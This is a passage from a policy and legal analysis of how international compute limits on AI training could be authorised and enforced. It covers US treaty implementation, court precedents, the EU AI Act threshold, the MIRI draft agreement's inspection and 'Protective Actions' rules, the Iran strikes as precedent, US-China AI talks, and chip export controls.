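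Congress also let the President refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and barred inspectors from sending samples to a foreign laboratory. The convention gives governments no such right to refuse, so the United States would break its promise to other members if a President used this power. American courts would still side with the President, because when a statute and a treaty conflict, they apply the later one.

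A compute statute could follow the same steps. Routine warrants would suit large data centres that companies have declared. To search an undeclared warehouse, officials would have to show a judge evidence such as heat images, electricity records or an employee's testimony. If the accusation came from a foreign government, that government might not want to share the intelligence behind it. The President's power to refuse an inspection would probably matter more than it has for chemicals, because military and intelligence agencies rent computing from the same companies that train frontier models.

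The process was also slow. Inspectors did not visit their first American commercial plant until May 2000, three years after the United States joined. Epoch AI puts the growth of frontier training compute at about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would increase 125-fold in three years. Negotiators of a compute treaty would need the implementing statutes ready before the treaty took effect.

### What American courts have decided

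In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the consular rights of 51 Mexican prisoners and had to review their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused in the case of José Medellín, whom it had sentenced to death for murder. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with the state, which executed him that August. Six of the nine justices agreed that the international court's ruling bound the United States internationally but was not law in American courts, and that the President could not make it law on his own.

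If a treaty body ordered a data centre in Texas to close, the operator could ignore the order until Congress made such orders enforceable. Congress has already done this for some Security Council decisions. The UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the President apply economic sanctions the Council orders under Article 41 of the UN Charter.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows that passing a statute may not be enough to authorise enforcement. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 Act, whose definition of a chemical weapon seemed to cover what she had done. All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Six read the Act narrowly because they doubted that Congress had meant to make local assaults federal crimes when it had not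 clearly said so.

Frontier training is a national industry, so a court would have less reason to treat it as a local matter. Congress would still be wise to state whether a compute limit covers university clusters, fine-tuning and several smaller runs combined. A prosecutor who relied on a vague phrase such as "dangerous AI development" could lose if the court read it to exclude local conduct.

The court decision most directly relevant to a compute threshold is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), from a federal appeals court in Washington. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had banned most uses of the pesticide methyl bromide but let its members agree on exemptions each year. An environmental group argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed more of the pesticide than the members' decisions permitted. The judges held that those decisions,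 which came after the United States had ratified the treaty, were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. They added that treating the decisions as law would raise serious constitutional doubts, because an international body would be making American law.

Suppose Congress enacts a treaty limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and an international body later votes to lower it to 10²⁵. An American developer could still lawfully carry out a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The US government would be breaking its commitment to the other members, but it could not legally stop the developer until Congress or an agency changed the domestic rule.

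The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to speed up its phase-out of ozone-depleting substances if the Montreal Protocol's members adopt a faster schedule. Congress could likewise pass a compute statute that requires an American agency to issue a new rule whenever the international threshold changes. Companies would then be obeying an American rule that they could contest in an American court. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to grant this power explicitly.

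### The free speech objection

Some lawyers doubt that Congress could limit training at all. Rinehart (2024), in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, cites John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who sees a "good (though untested) argument" that the First Amendment protects the use of lawfully gathered data to train a large model. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, and Rinehart relies on lower-court rulings that treated software as speech in disputes over encryption. An appeals panel struck down export rules on encryption code in *Bernstein v. United States*, and another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

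*Bernstein* and *Junger* are weaker precedents than they appear. In *Bernstein*, the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The judges in *Junger* sent the case back to a lower court without striking anything down, and accepted that national security can justify restrictions. Both plaintiffs also wanted to publish code, whereas a compute limit would restrict how many operations a company's machines perform, whatever the data contains. Courts usually uphold such rules if they serve an important interest and burden no more speech than necessary. A cap would probably survive a challenge if Congress justified it by the risk of catastrophe, but would be much less likely to if Congress objected to the content of models' output.

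Rinehart finds no clear presidential power to stop AI training in the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to make developers report safety tests, or in the President's emergency powers. He concludes that Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

### National laws with effects abroad

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes starting with national law and then adding international oversight. Developers would notify their government of a large run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval. Auditors might send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre, and a chip that failed to reply in time might be being used for an undeclared run. An international agency would then check each country's rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified regime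 could not import the most advanced chips.

The plan depends on a concentrated industry. Belfield counts between one and three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control. Exporting countries would use their own laws to coerce, and the agency would only certify. That makes the plan easier to start than a treaty body with its own powers. However, China could respond by making more of its own chips, and Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades.

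The certification scheme from Robert Trager and others also relies on national law. Each country's own regulator would supervise its companies, and certified countries would pass national laws restricting trade with uncertified ones. The scheme is partly modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The standards are not legally binding, but banks and national regulators treat countries on its "grey list" with more suspicion. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that a listing cuts capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

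A bill before the U.S. Senate would put conditions on foreign countries without involving an international organisation. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers any site that develops or runs AI at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts with very dense server racks or liquid cooling. The freeze would last until Congress passed laws on federal approval of AI products, workers' share of the gains, electricity bills, the environment, local consent and union jobs, and expressly ended the freeze. The Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites.

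The bill's export clause would require the Commerce Secretary to ban sales of chips and computers for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without comparable laws. A country would need laws comparable to all those the bill lists, so one with strict safety reviews might fail because it subsidises data centres. The United States has not passed these laws itself. Hardly any country would qualify when the ban began, and American allies would lose their supply along with China.

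The bill would not limit training compute. Existing data centres could keep operating, and one with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes much closer to setting a limit. According to a hostile opinion article, *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), it would pause all training and modification of systems above 10²⁵ operations until a new department had staff and safety rules. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026), people who recklessly broke the pause could face 20 years in prison, and the department could order dangerous systems offline.

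Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The Senate sent the moratorium bill to its commerce committee, and an Associated Press report carried by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), described it as unlikely to advance. Heffernan writes that Ocasio-Cortez's House version had 20 co-sponsors by early November, while the superintelligence bill had received no hearing or vote in either chamber. All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

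Supporters of a data center moratorium may do better in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and a group of House Democrats has since called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The Republican senator Josh Hawley also wants one, Newsweek reported in *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, by American Journal News' count in *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), and opponents can block most bills that lack 60 votes. Trump could also veto any bill that passed.

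It is also unclear what voters have asked for. American Journal News cites an ABC News poll in which 66% of Americans opposed building more data centres, but the complaints Newsweek lists are about electricity bills, pollution, noise and secretive deals. A voter who wants to keep a data centre out of town may not care how much compute OpenAI uses elsewhere. If Congress treated opposition to data centres as support for a cap on training, it could lose the public support that legislatures are supposed to bring.

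### The European threshold and the White House accord

The EU already has a way for a legislature to let another body change a threshold. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, allowed the European Commission to change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by delegated act. A delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. They can also revoke the Commission's power to do this.

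The AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, so it binds companies without national implementing statutes. If an international body lowered its threshold, the EU could follow within months. But a lower threshold would only bring more developers under the existing duties to assess and report risks. The EU would need a new law to prohibit training above the threshold. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a risky model from the European market and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Since most of the world's AI compute is outside Europe, these powers mostly affect what companies can sell in Europe.

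The Trump administration has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026 the President and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. If a company refused its auditor, no judge could issue a warrant under the accord. The accord may help a later statute by getting companies used to outside auditors, or it may give Congress an excuse to wait.

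### Coercing people who have no vote

American voters can remove the members of Congress who vote for an export ban, but people in India or Brazil, who might lose access to chips, cannot. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh made a similar complaint about immigration in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), arguing that a state which uses force to keep foreigners out owes them a justification, through institutions in which they can take part. David Miller replied in 2010 that closing off one option is not coercion if people still have other good ones.

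Miller's reply would work for a country that could buy chips elsewhere, but it is much less convincing when nearly all the advanced chips come from a few firms whose sales the US government can restrict. A legislature can fairly say that it owes nobody its country's most dangerous technology, but that defence covers only goods that are plausibly dangerous and really are its country's own. It would not justify refusing chips to another country because that country's data centres lack union jobs.

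A trade dispute over shrimp suggests how a legislature could treat outsiders better. In 1989 Congress passed a law that banned shrimp imports from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles as American boats had to. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. Its appeal judges ruled in 1998 that the United States had a legitimate aim but had applied the law unfairly, by demanding essentially the same methods everywhere and by negotiating seriously with only some of the countries affected. The United States then accepted other methods that worked equally well and offered talks to the other countries. In 2001 the judges upheld the revised policy.

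A chip export clause could follow that example by accepting any domestic regime that reliably stops prohibited runs, and by telling countries whose regimes fall short why they failed and giving them time to comply. Foreigners would still have no vote on the rule, but they would have a hearing and a way to comply. Countries that value their independence might resent the clause, and it would do little to persuade China.

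### Consent in Beijing

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, has nearly 3,000 members. Lower-level congresses elect them from candidates whom the Communist Party has vetted, and the full congress has never rejected a bill. Its Standing Committee, which ratifies treaties, is only slightly more independent. In 1999 it refused to pass a government amendment on fuel taxes, but passed it six months later. Chinese citizens cannot vote out leaders for agreeing to a compute limit or for abandoning it.

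China could still carry out a treaty. The Standing Committee ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, a year after the government had issued rules on controlled chemicals, and international inspectors have since made hundreds of visits. Local officials may be the greater danger. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and elsewhere under-reported emissions to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. Cities competing for AI companies would have similar reasons to protect a data centre. Enforcement would then depend on how much the central leadership cared, and a court would be unlikely to compel it to act.

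A deal between the United States and China would rest on very different kinds of consent in each country. For a formal treaty, an American President needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate and then a statute that judges are willing to enforce. A Chinese leader mainly needs the agreement of the Party leadership. Someone who thinks authority comes from elected legislatures might object that only Americans would be bound democratically, since the treaty would bind the Chinese by decree.

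The United States accepted that imbalance in 1988, when the Senate voted 93 to 5 for the treaty that eliminated Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet legislature was no more of a check on its leaders than China's is now, but the senators could rely on the treaty's inspectors. American inspectors monitored a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors monitored one in Utah. Chinese negotiators would also have doubts, because an American President cannot promise that Congress will pass the implementing statute, and Congress might again let the President refuse inspections that the treaty requires.

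## The case for a coalition of powerful states acting in self-defence

A compute limit will fail unless the US and Chinese governments both want it, whichever institution approves it. Their countries hold most of the world's AI compute, and neither the Security Council nor a foreign legislature can coerce them. Advocates of a coalition conclude that the two governments should agree on the limit between themselves, bring in the other states they need, and stop anyone who breaks it.

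Powerful states have started treaties before. American and Soviet negotiators settled most of the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty privately, then presented identical drafts in Geneva in August 1967. Other governments obtained some changes, and almost every state has since joined.

A coalition could also act faster than the Council. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council authorised force on 29 November, almost four months later, even though no permanent member used its veto. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

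The moral argument for acting early is that a country can usually survive a first attack and fight back, but nobody could fight back after an AI system had killed everyone. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% will find it hard to tell a government to wait for a UN Security Council vote that Russia can veto. However, the government that wants to strike is also the one estimating the risk, and a government that doubts the estimate will see the strike as aggression.

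Two rival states would be more convincing acting together than alone because their interests differ. Thompson gives the same reason for the weight of the Council's approval. If both rivals called a third country's training run dangerous, other countries would have some reason to believe them. But those countries might also suspect the two rivals, who lead in AI, of using a cap to stop anyone else from catching up.

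### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed plan for such a coalition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's fifteen-article draft agreement. They accept that the political will for it does not exist yet, but want a text ready in case leaders become alarmed.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must show its code and data to the coalition's technical staff, and may start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. Existing models may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

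Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, must keep them in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at 40% of peak speed they would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone evading the rule would therefore need years or many hidden sites to reach that total.

An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Its decisions require consensus, and each member can veto the technical staff's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other states can join the coalition, raise complaints and suggest amendments, but they have no vote, and the Council can amend the agreement for everyone.

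Under Article XI, a government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If that does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Each country must accept up to 20 such inspections a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

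Article XII defines Protective Actions to include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Any member may take them against another member or an outsider, without a vote of the Council, on these conditions:

- Evidence: there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits has this aim.
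- Necessity and proportionality: force is a last resort. Except in an emergency, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first.
- Limited aims: the acting state may not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime.
- Public statement: as soon as security permits, the acting state names its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop.
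- Termination: the action ends when the coalition certifies that the activity has stopped, when the target's chips have verifiably gone, or when the acting state decides that the threat is over.
- Later review: the Executive Council examines the action and can penalise a state that broke the conditions.

Members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions. The coalition could still act against a state after it leaves the agreement. Under Article XV, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty lets a member leave after six months with its data centres intact. The MIRI version fixes this major weakness, provided that a government determined to leave would dismantle its AI industry first.

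### When the two members accuse each other

Suppose American intelligence finds a building in Inner Mongolia that draws as much power as a large data centre but appears in no Chinese declaration. China replies within five days that it is an aluminium smelter. The United States asks for a challenge inspection, which needs the consensus of a Council that is half Chinese. The articles on the Council and on disputes do not require an accused member to recuse itself, so China can block both the inspection and any finding of a violation. China would face the same obstacle if it accused the Pentagon.

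Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop them, so a suspected state cannot block one on its own. No member has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the rule would work under pressure.

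Article XII would let the United States use force alone, even if the Executive Council were deadlocked, as long as it judged its own evidence credible. The Council could not condemn the action afterwards without US agreement. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own sites and escape censure for striking the other's, so the rules would obstruct inspections more than strikes. China could also retaliate within the rules, because its inspectors could refuse to approve any US training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

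The draft does reduce the danger of a mistake. Each government would run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical staff learned, and neither would be allowed to deliberately hide sites from the other's satellites. American and Soviet negotiators had no judge above them either. In 1983 the United States detected a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty limiting missile defences, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The two sides had time to argue about a radar for six years, but a training run might be over in a few weeks.

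The simplest fix would be to let an inspection proceed unless both members objected. Each government would then have to admit its rival's inspectors on demand, which may be why the draft requires consensus.

### Self-defence before an attack

Scher and colleagues base the right to take Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately. Governments and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state may use force before an attack.

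On the strictest reading of the right to self-defence, a state may not use force before it is attacked. A wider reading permits anticipatory self-defence when an attack is imminent. Its usual source is the *Caroline* incident of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

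Some writers would also allow preventive force, against a danger that is not yet imminent. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), whose author helped draft US reports to the UN Security Council on the use of force, maintains that the US government has never adopted this theory. The Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The United States voted in favour, and argued that force against a state is not justified merely because that state has the capacity to destroy another.

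Training a model is even further from an armed attack than building a reactor. The developer may intend no harm, the run may produce nothing dangerous, and if the model later attacked people without human direction, it would be unclear whether any state was responsible for the attack. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice ruled that even supplying weapons to rebels in another country did not amount to an armed attack.

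A better argument relies on a test for imminence that Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012. Under his test, states would consider, among other things, how probable and how large an attack would be, and whether they will have another chance to prevent it. A dangerous training run might count as an imminent threat by that standard in its last hours, because nobody can recall a model once copies exist. But Bethlehem was writing about armed groups that plan attacks, and a developer who exceeds a compute limit may not plan to attack anyone. The argument would be much stronger with evidence that a government meant to use the model as a weapon.

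States can also plead necessity, which does not require an attacker. The plea allows a state to break an obligation if it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. But it does not excuse breaking the few rules from which states may never depart, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them. The plea might excuse the United States for breaking a trade agreement to keep chips from a reckless developer, but not for bombing the developer's data centre.

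Bombing a data centre to stop a training run would probably be illegal without the Security Council's approval. Supporters could argue that it was "illegal but legitimate", as the Kosovo commission concluded about NATO's bombing in 1999. That would be harder to argue for a training run, because NATO could point to killings that had already begun.

### Members, outsiders and consent

A coalition could argue that its members had agreed in advance to let the others use force against them if they broke the limits. A state can consent to foreign force on its territory, but lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government now objects.

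In 1960 Cyprus accepted a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey each act alone if they could not act together, but only to restore the island's constitutional arrangements. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974. The Security Council formally disapproved, and Turkish troops are still on the island. Article XII contains similar promises about limited aims, and Cyprus shows that such promises may do little to restrain a state once its troops have landed.

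A state that stayed out of a treaty limiting training compute would not have consented to its limits. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Article 35 requires a third state to accept an obligation expressly and in writing. China has joined the convention. The United States never ratified it but treats much of it as customary law.

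The United States and China could promise each other not to object to a strike on an Indian data centre, but that promise would not remove India's right under the UN Charter not to be attacked. India could lawfully defend itself and ask other states to help. If the coalition's agreement conflicted with the Charter, the Charter would prevail under Article 103.

The coalition would still have lawful ways to pressure states outside it. Members could refuse to sell chips to non-members, within the limits of their trade agreements. A ban on large training runs could also become customary law if states generally observed it as a legal duty, but that would probably take years. A Chapter VII resolution would be quicker, so even a coalition that bypassed the Security Council when setting its limit would have good reason to seek one before using force against a non-member.

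### Deterrence without permission, or force with accountability

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an arrangement that needs no agreement between governments. If a government saw a rival making a bid for dominance through AI, it would sabotage the project, covertly at first and, if that failed, perhaps by striking data centres. Each government would hold back from making such a bid because it knew its rivals could do this. The paper argues that this already describes relations among the leading AI powers.

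The arrangement could work between governments that would never sign a treaty. But if sabotage is secret, other governments and the saboteur's own voters have no evidence by which to judge it. If a training run failed, its developer might not know whether a rival or a software fault was responsible, and could retaliate for an accident. The governments also wouldn't know how much compute each would tolerate from the other unless they discussed it. Scher and colleagues also rely on deterrence, but they put the conditions in writing so that everyone knows what would provoke an attack and when it should stop.

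Buchanan and Keohane wanted much tighter control over the use of force. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they accepted that a state might justifiably act before a threat was imminent to protect basic human rights, but only if it first presented its evidence to the Security Council and agreed to an impartial inquiry afterwards. If the inquiry found that the state had misrepresented the threat or used excessive force, the state would face penalties, such as paying for the damage. States that had wrongly opposed a justified action would also face penalties.

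If the Council failed to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, under the same duty to account for itself. Buchanan and Keohane hoped that Council members would act more responsibly if they knew they could be bypassed.

An impartial inquiry would improve on Article XII, under which the state that used force helps to judge its own use of force. If enough chips and records survived a strike, investigators could establish whether a training run had passed the threshold, but not whether the finished model would have been dangerous. Investigators searched Iraq after 2003 and reported that it had no stockpiles of banned weapons, but those investigating a strike could not examine a model that was never finished.

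Falling back on a coalition of democracies to authorise enforcement would work badly for compute limits, because the coalition would include the United States and exclude China. China would see the coalition's approval of an American attack as the United States authorising itself. A panel without either country would be more credible, but neither government seems likely to accept its judgement.

### The strikes on Iran

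Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent for Protective Actions. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The US Mission to the United Nations reported the US attack to the Security Council as collective self-defence of Israel in its *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025). The letter named Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan as the targets and said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. It cited decades of Iranian attacks and failed diplomacy, but did not allege that a nuclear attack was imminent. Iran rejected the claim as a "false pretence of pre-emptive self-defence" in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated.

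The June operation fits parts of Article XII, since it had named targets and a narrow aim, and ended quickly. The United States and Israel attacked again eight months later, on 28 February 2026, with much wider aims. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) justified the campaign as protecting American forces, allies and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and also cited Iran's missiles and nuclear programme.

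The United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* records that, at an emergency Council meeting, the American representative spoke of dismantling Iran's missile capabilities and told Iranians that "your freedom is at hand". Iran's delegate said that the attackers openly sought regime change. Article XII would forbid regime change as a hidden aim.

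One critic, writing in Just Security, found no imminent threat that could justify the new war. Shortly before it began, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that Iran was not enriching uranium, and Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week. Both facts make it hard to argue that the United States had run out of peaceful options.

Foreign governments were divided. China, Russia and Pakistan criticised the strikes at the emergency meeting, while Bahrain, speaking for the Gulf states, blamed Iran for firing on its neighbours. Britain said it had played no part in the strikes. Just Security reports that Spain, and initially Britain, restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal.

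The Council later condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution on Iran and Gulf States* (2026). Middle East Eye noted that the resolution did not mention the United States or Israel. The United States would have vetoed any resolution that condemned them.

The United States then supported a Gulf proposal to authorise "all necessary means" to keep the Strait of Hormuz open. The sponsors weakened it to avoid a veto, as Newsday (2026) reported, but Russia and China vetoed it anyway on 7 April. The vote was 11 to 2 with two abstentions, according to The Jordan Times' *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

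Congress had not authorised either operation. The Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution to restrain the President after the June 2025 strikes. It rejected another by the same margin in March 2026, and the House then voted 219 to 212 against one, according to JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026).

By June 2026 enough members had changed their minds for the House to vote 215 to 208 to end American involvement, with four Republicans in favour, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The Senate agreed by 50 to 48 on 23 June, but the measure was not legally binding, according to Michigan Public's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026). The House passed another resolution in July, but a similar effort failed in the Senate. Representative Gregory Meeks then planned a resolution to sue the administration for ignoring the votes, The Philadelphia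 Inquirer (2026) reported.

The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The exception is a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and the IAEA has never inspected.

The IAEA also lost most of its access because of the strikes. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that its inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. By November 2026 they could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to near weapons grade. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Talks on new limits have made no progress,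 and on 12 November President Trump suggested he did not need a deal.

A strike on a data centre might do more lasting damage than the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Data centres are large buildings above ground, whereas the enrichment plant at Fordow is inside a mountain. Only a few firms could replace the chips. But a model file is much easier to move than uranium, so a developer could send a copy abroad before the attack.

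Governments might also be less willing to declare their data centres if they thought an inspector's report could lead to an attack. Military action followed IAEA findings on Iran in both 2025 and 2026, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover. The precedent is also a poor guide to enforcing a limit against China, a member of the coalition's own Executive Council, because China has nuclear weapons with which to retaliate and Iran had none.

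### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two sides were to meet by November. China's State Council called the talks an AI dialogue but described them in almost the same terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, in which the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for reporting AI incidents.

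On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the US and China had established the dialogue and were still setting up the incident channel. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported his earlier statement that future talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. It also reported that China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but repeated that the UN should have the central role.

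Even the incident channel requires some domestic preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

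Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their agreement. Governments would begin with joint declarations and research on verification, then set up secure channels between officials, give advance notice of large training runs and exchange confidential lists of data centres. Only then would they negotiate a cap. The incident channel would be an early step on this route. Advance notice of training runs would be a much better sign that a coalition was possible, because each government would have to reveal some of its developers' plans that it would rather keep secret. Advance notice was not among the topics Bessent described in November.

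## What authority each enforcement measure needs

Governments can use several of the milder enforcement measures without Security Council approval or a deal between the United States and China. A state may generally decide what companies do on its territory and which goods leave it. To act on another state's territory or aboard its ships, it needs that state's consent, a Security Council mandate under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, or a valid claim of self-defence. Its officials also need authority under domestic law, and either the domestic or the international authority can lapse while the other remains in force.

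The table uses American law as the domestic example, because most of the chips are in the United States or depend on its technology.

| Measure | International authority | Domestic authority (US) | If one source is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | None, within the limits of trade agreements | Export Control Reform Act; allies use their own export laws | Each supplier's controls continue without the others, but buyers may switch suppliers |
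| Chip registry | None for a national registry; an agreement to share data | Export licence conditions; a new statute for chips at home | National registries continue without sharing |
| Licences for training runs | None, though a treaty can require them | New statute | The national licence outlives the treaty; without the statute, companies are free to train |
| Resident inspectors | Host state's consent, usually by treaty | Statute, plus the owner's permission or a warrant | If the host withdraws, satellites and spying remain |
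| Challenge inspections | As above; the Council can also order a host to admit inspectors | Statute, plus permission or a criminal search warrant | As above |
| Chips that stop without a renewed licence | Host's consent to install them; agreement among the key holders | Export licence conditions; a new statute for chips at home | If a required key holder refuses, the chips stop when the current licence runs out |
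| Financial sanctions | None for a state's own sanctions; a Council resolution to bind all states | IEEPA; UN Participation Act for Council sanctions | American sanctions continue without the Council, and Council sanctions without IEEPA |
| Interdiction at sea | Consent of the ship's country of registration, or a Council resolution | Orders to the Navy or Coast Guard | Customs searches in port continue |
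| Cyber sabotage | Disputed; strongest as a response to a treaty violation | Presidential approval, with reports to Congress | The operation can continue in secret, with a weaker legal defence |
| Strikes on facilities | Council resolution or self-defence | Congress, though Presidents have acted without it | A state can still strike, but others may treat it as an aggressor |

### Export controls and registries

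The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises American chip controls. Its central section, *Authority of the President* in the U.S. Code, requires the President to control exports of items under US jurisdiction, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. These controls apply to foreigners as well as Americans. The Commerce Department claims jurisdiction over many chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment, which lets it stop TSMC from supplying a Chinese customer. The department can block or allow exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

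In November 2026 the department extended its controls to data centres. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad, so a data centre operator in Malaysia may need American permission if it takes on a large Chinese customer.

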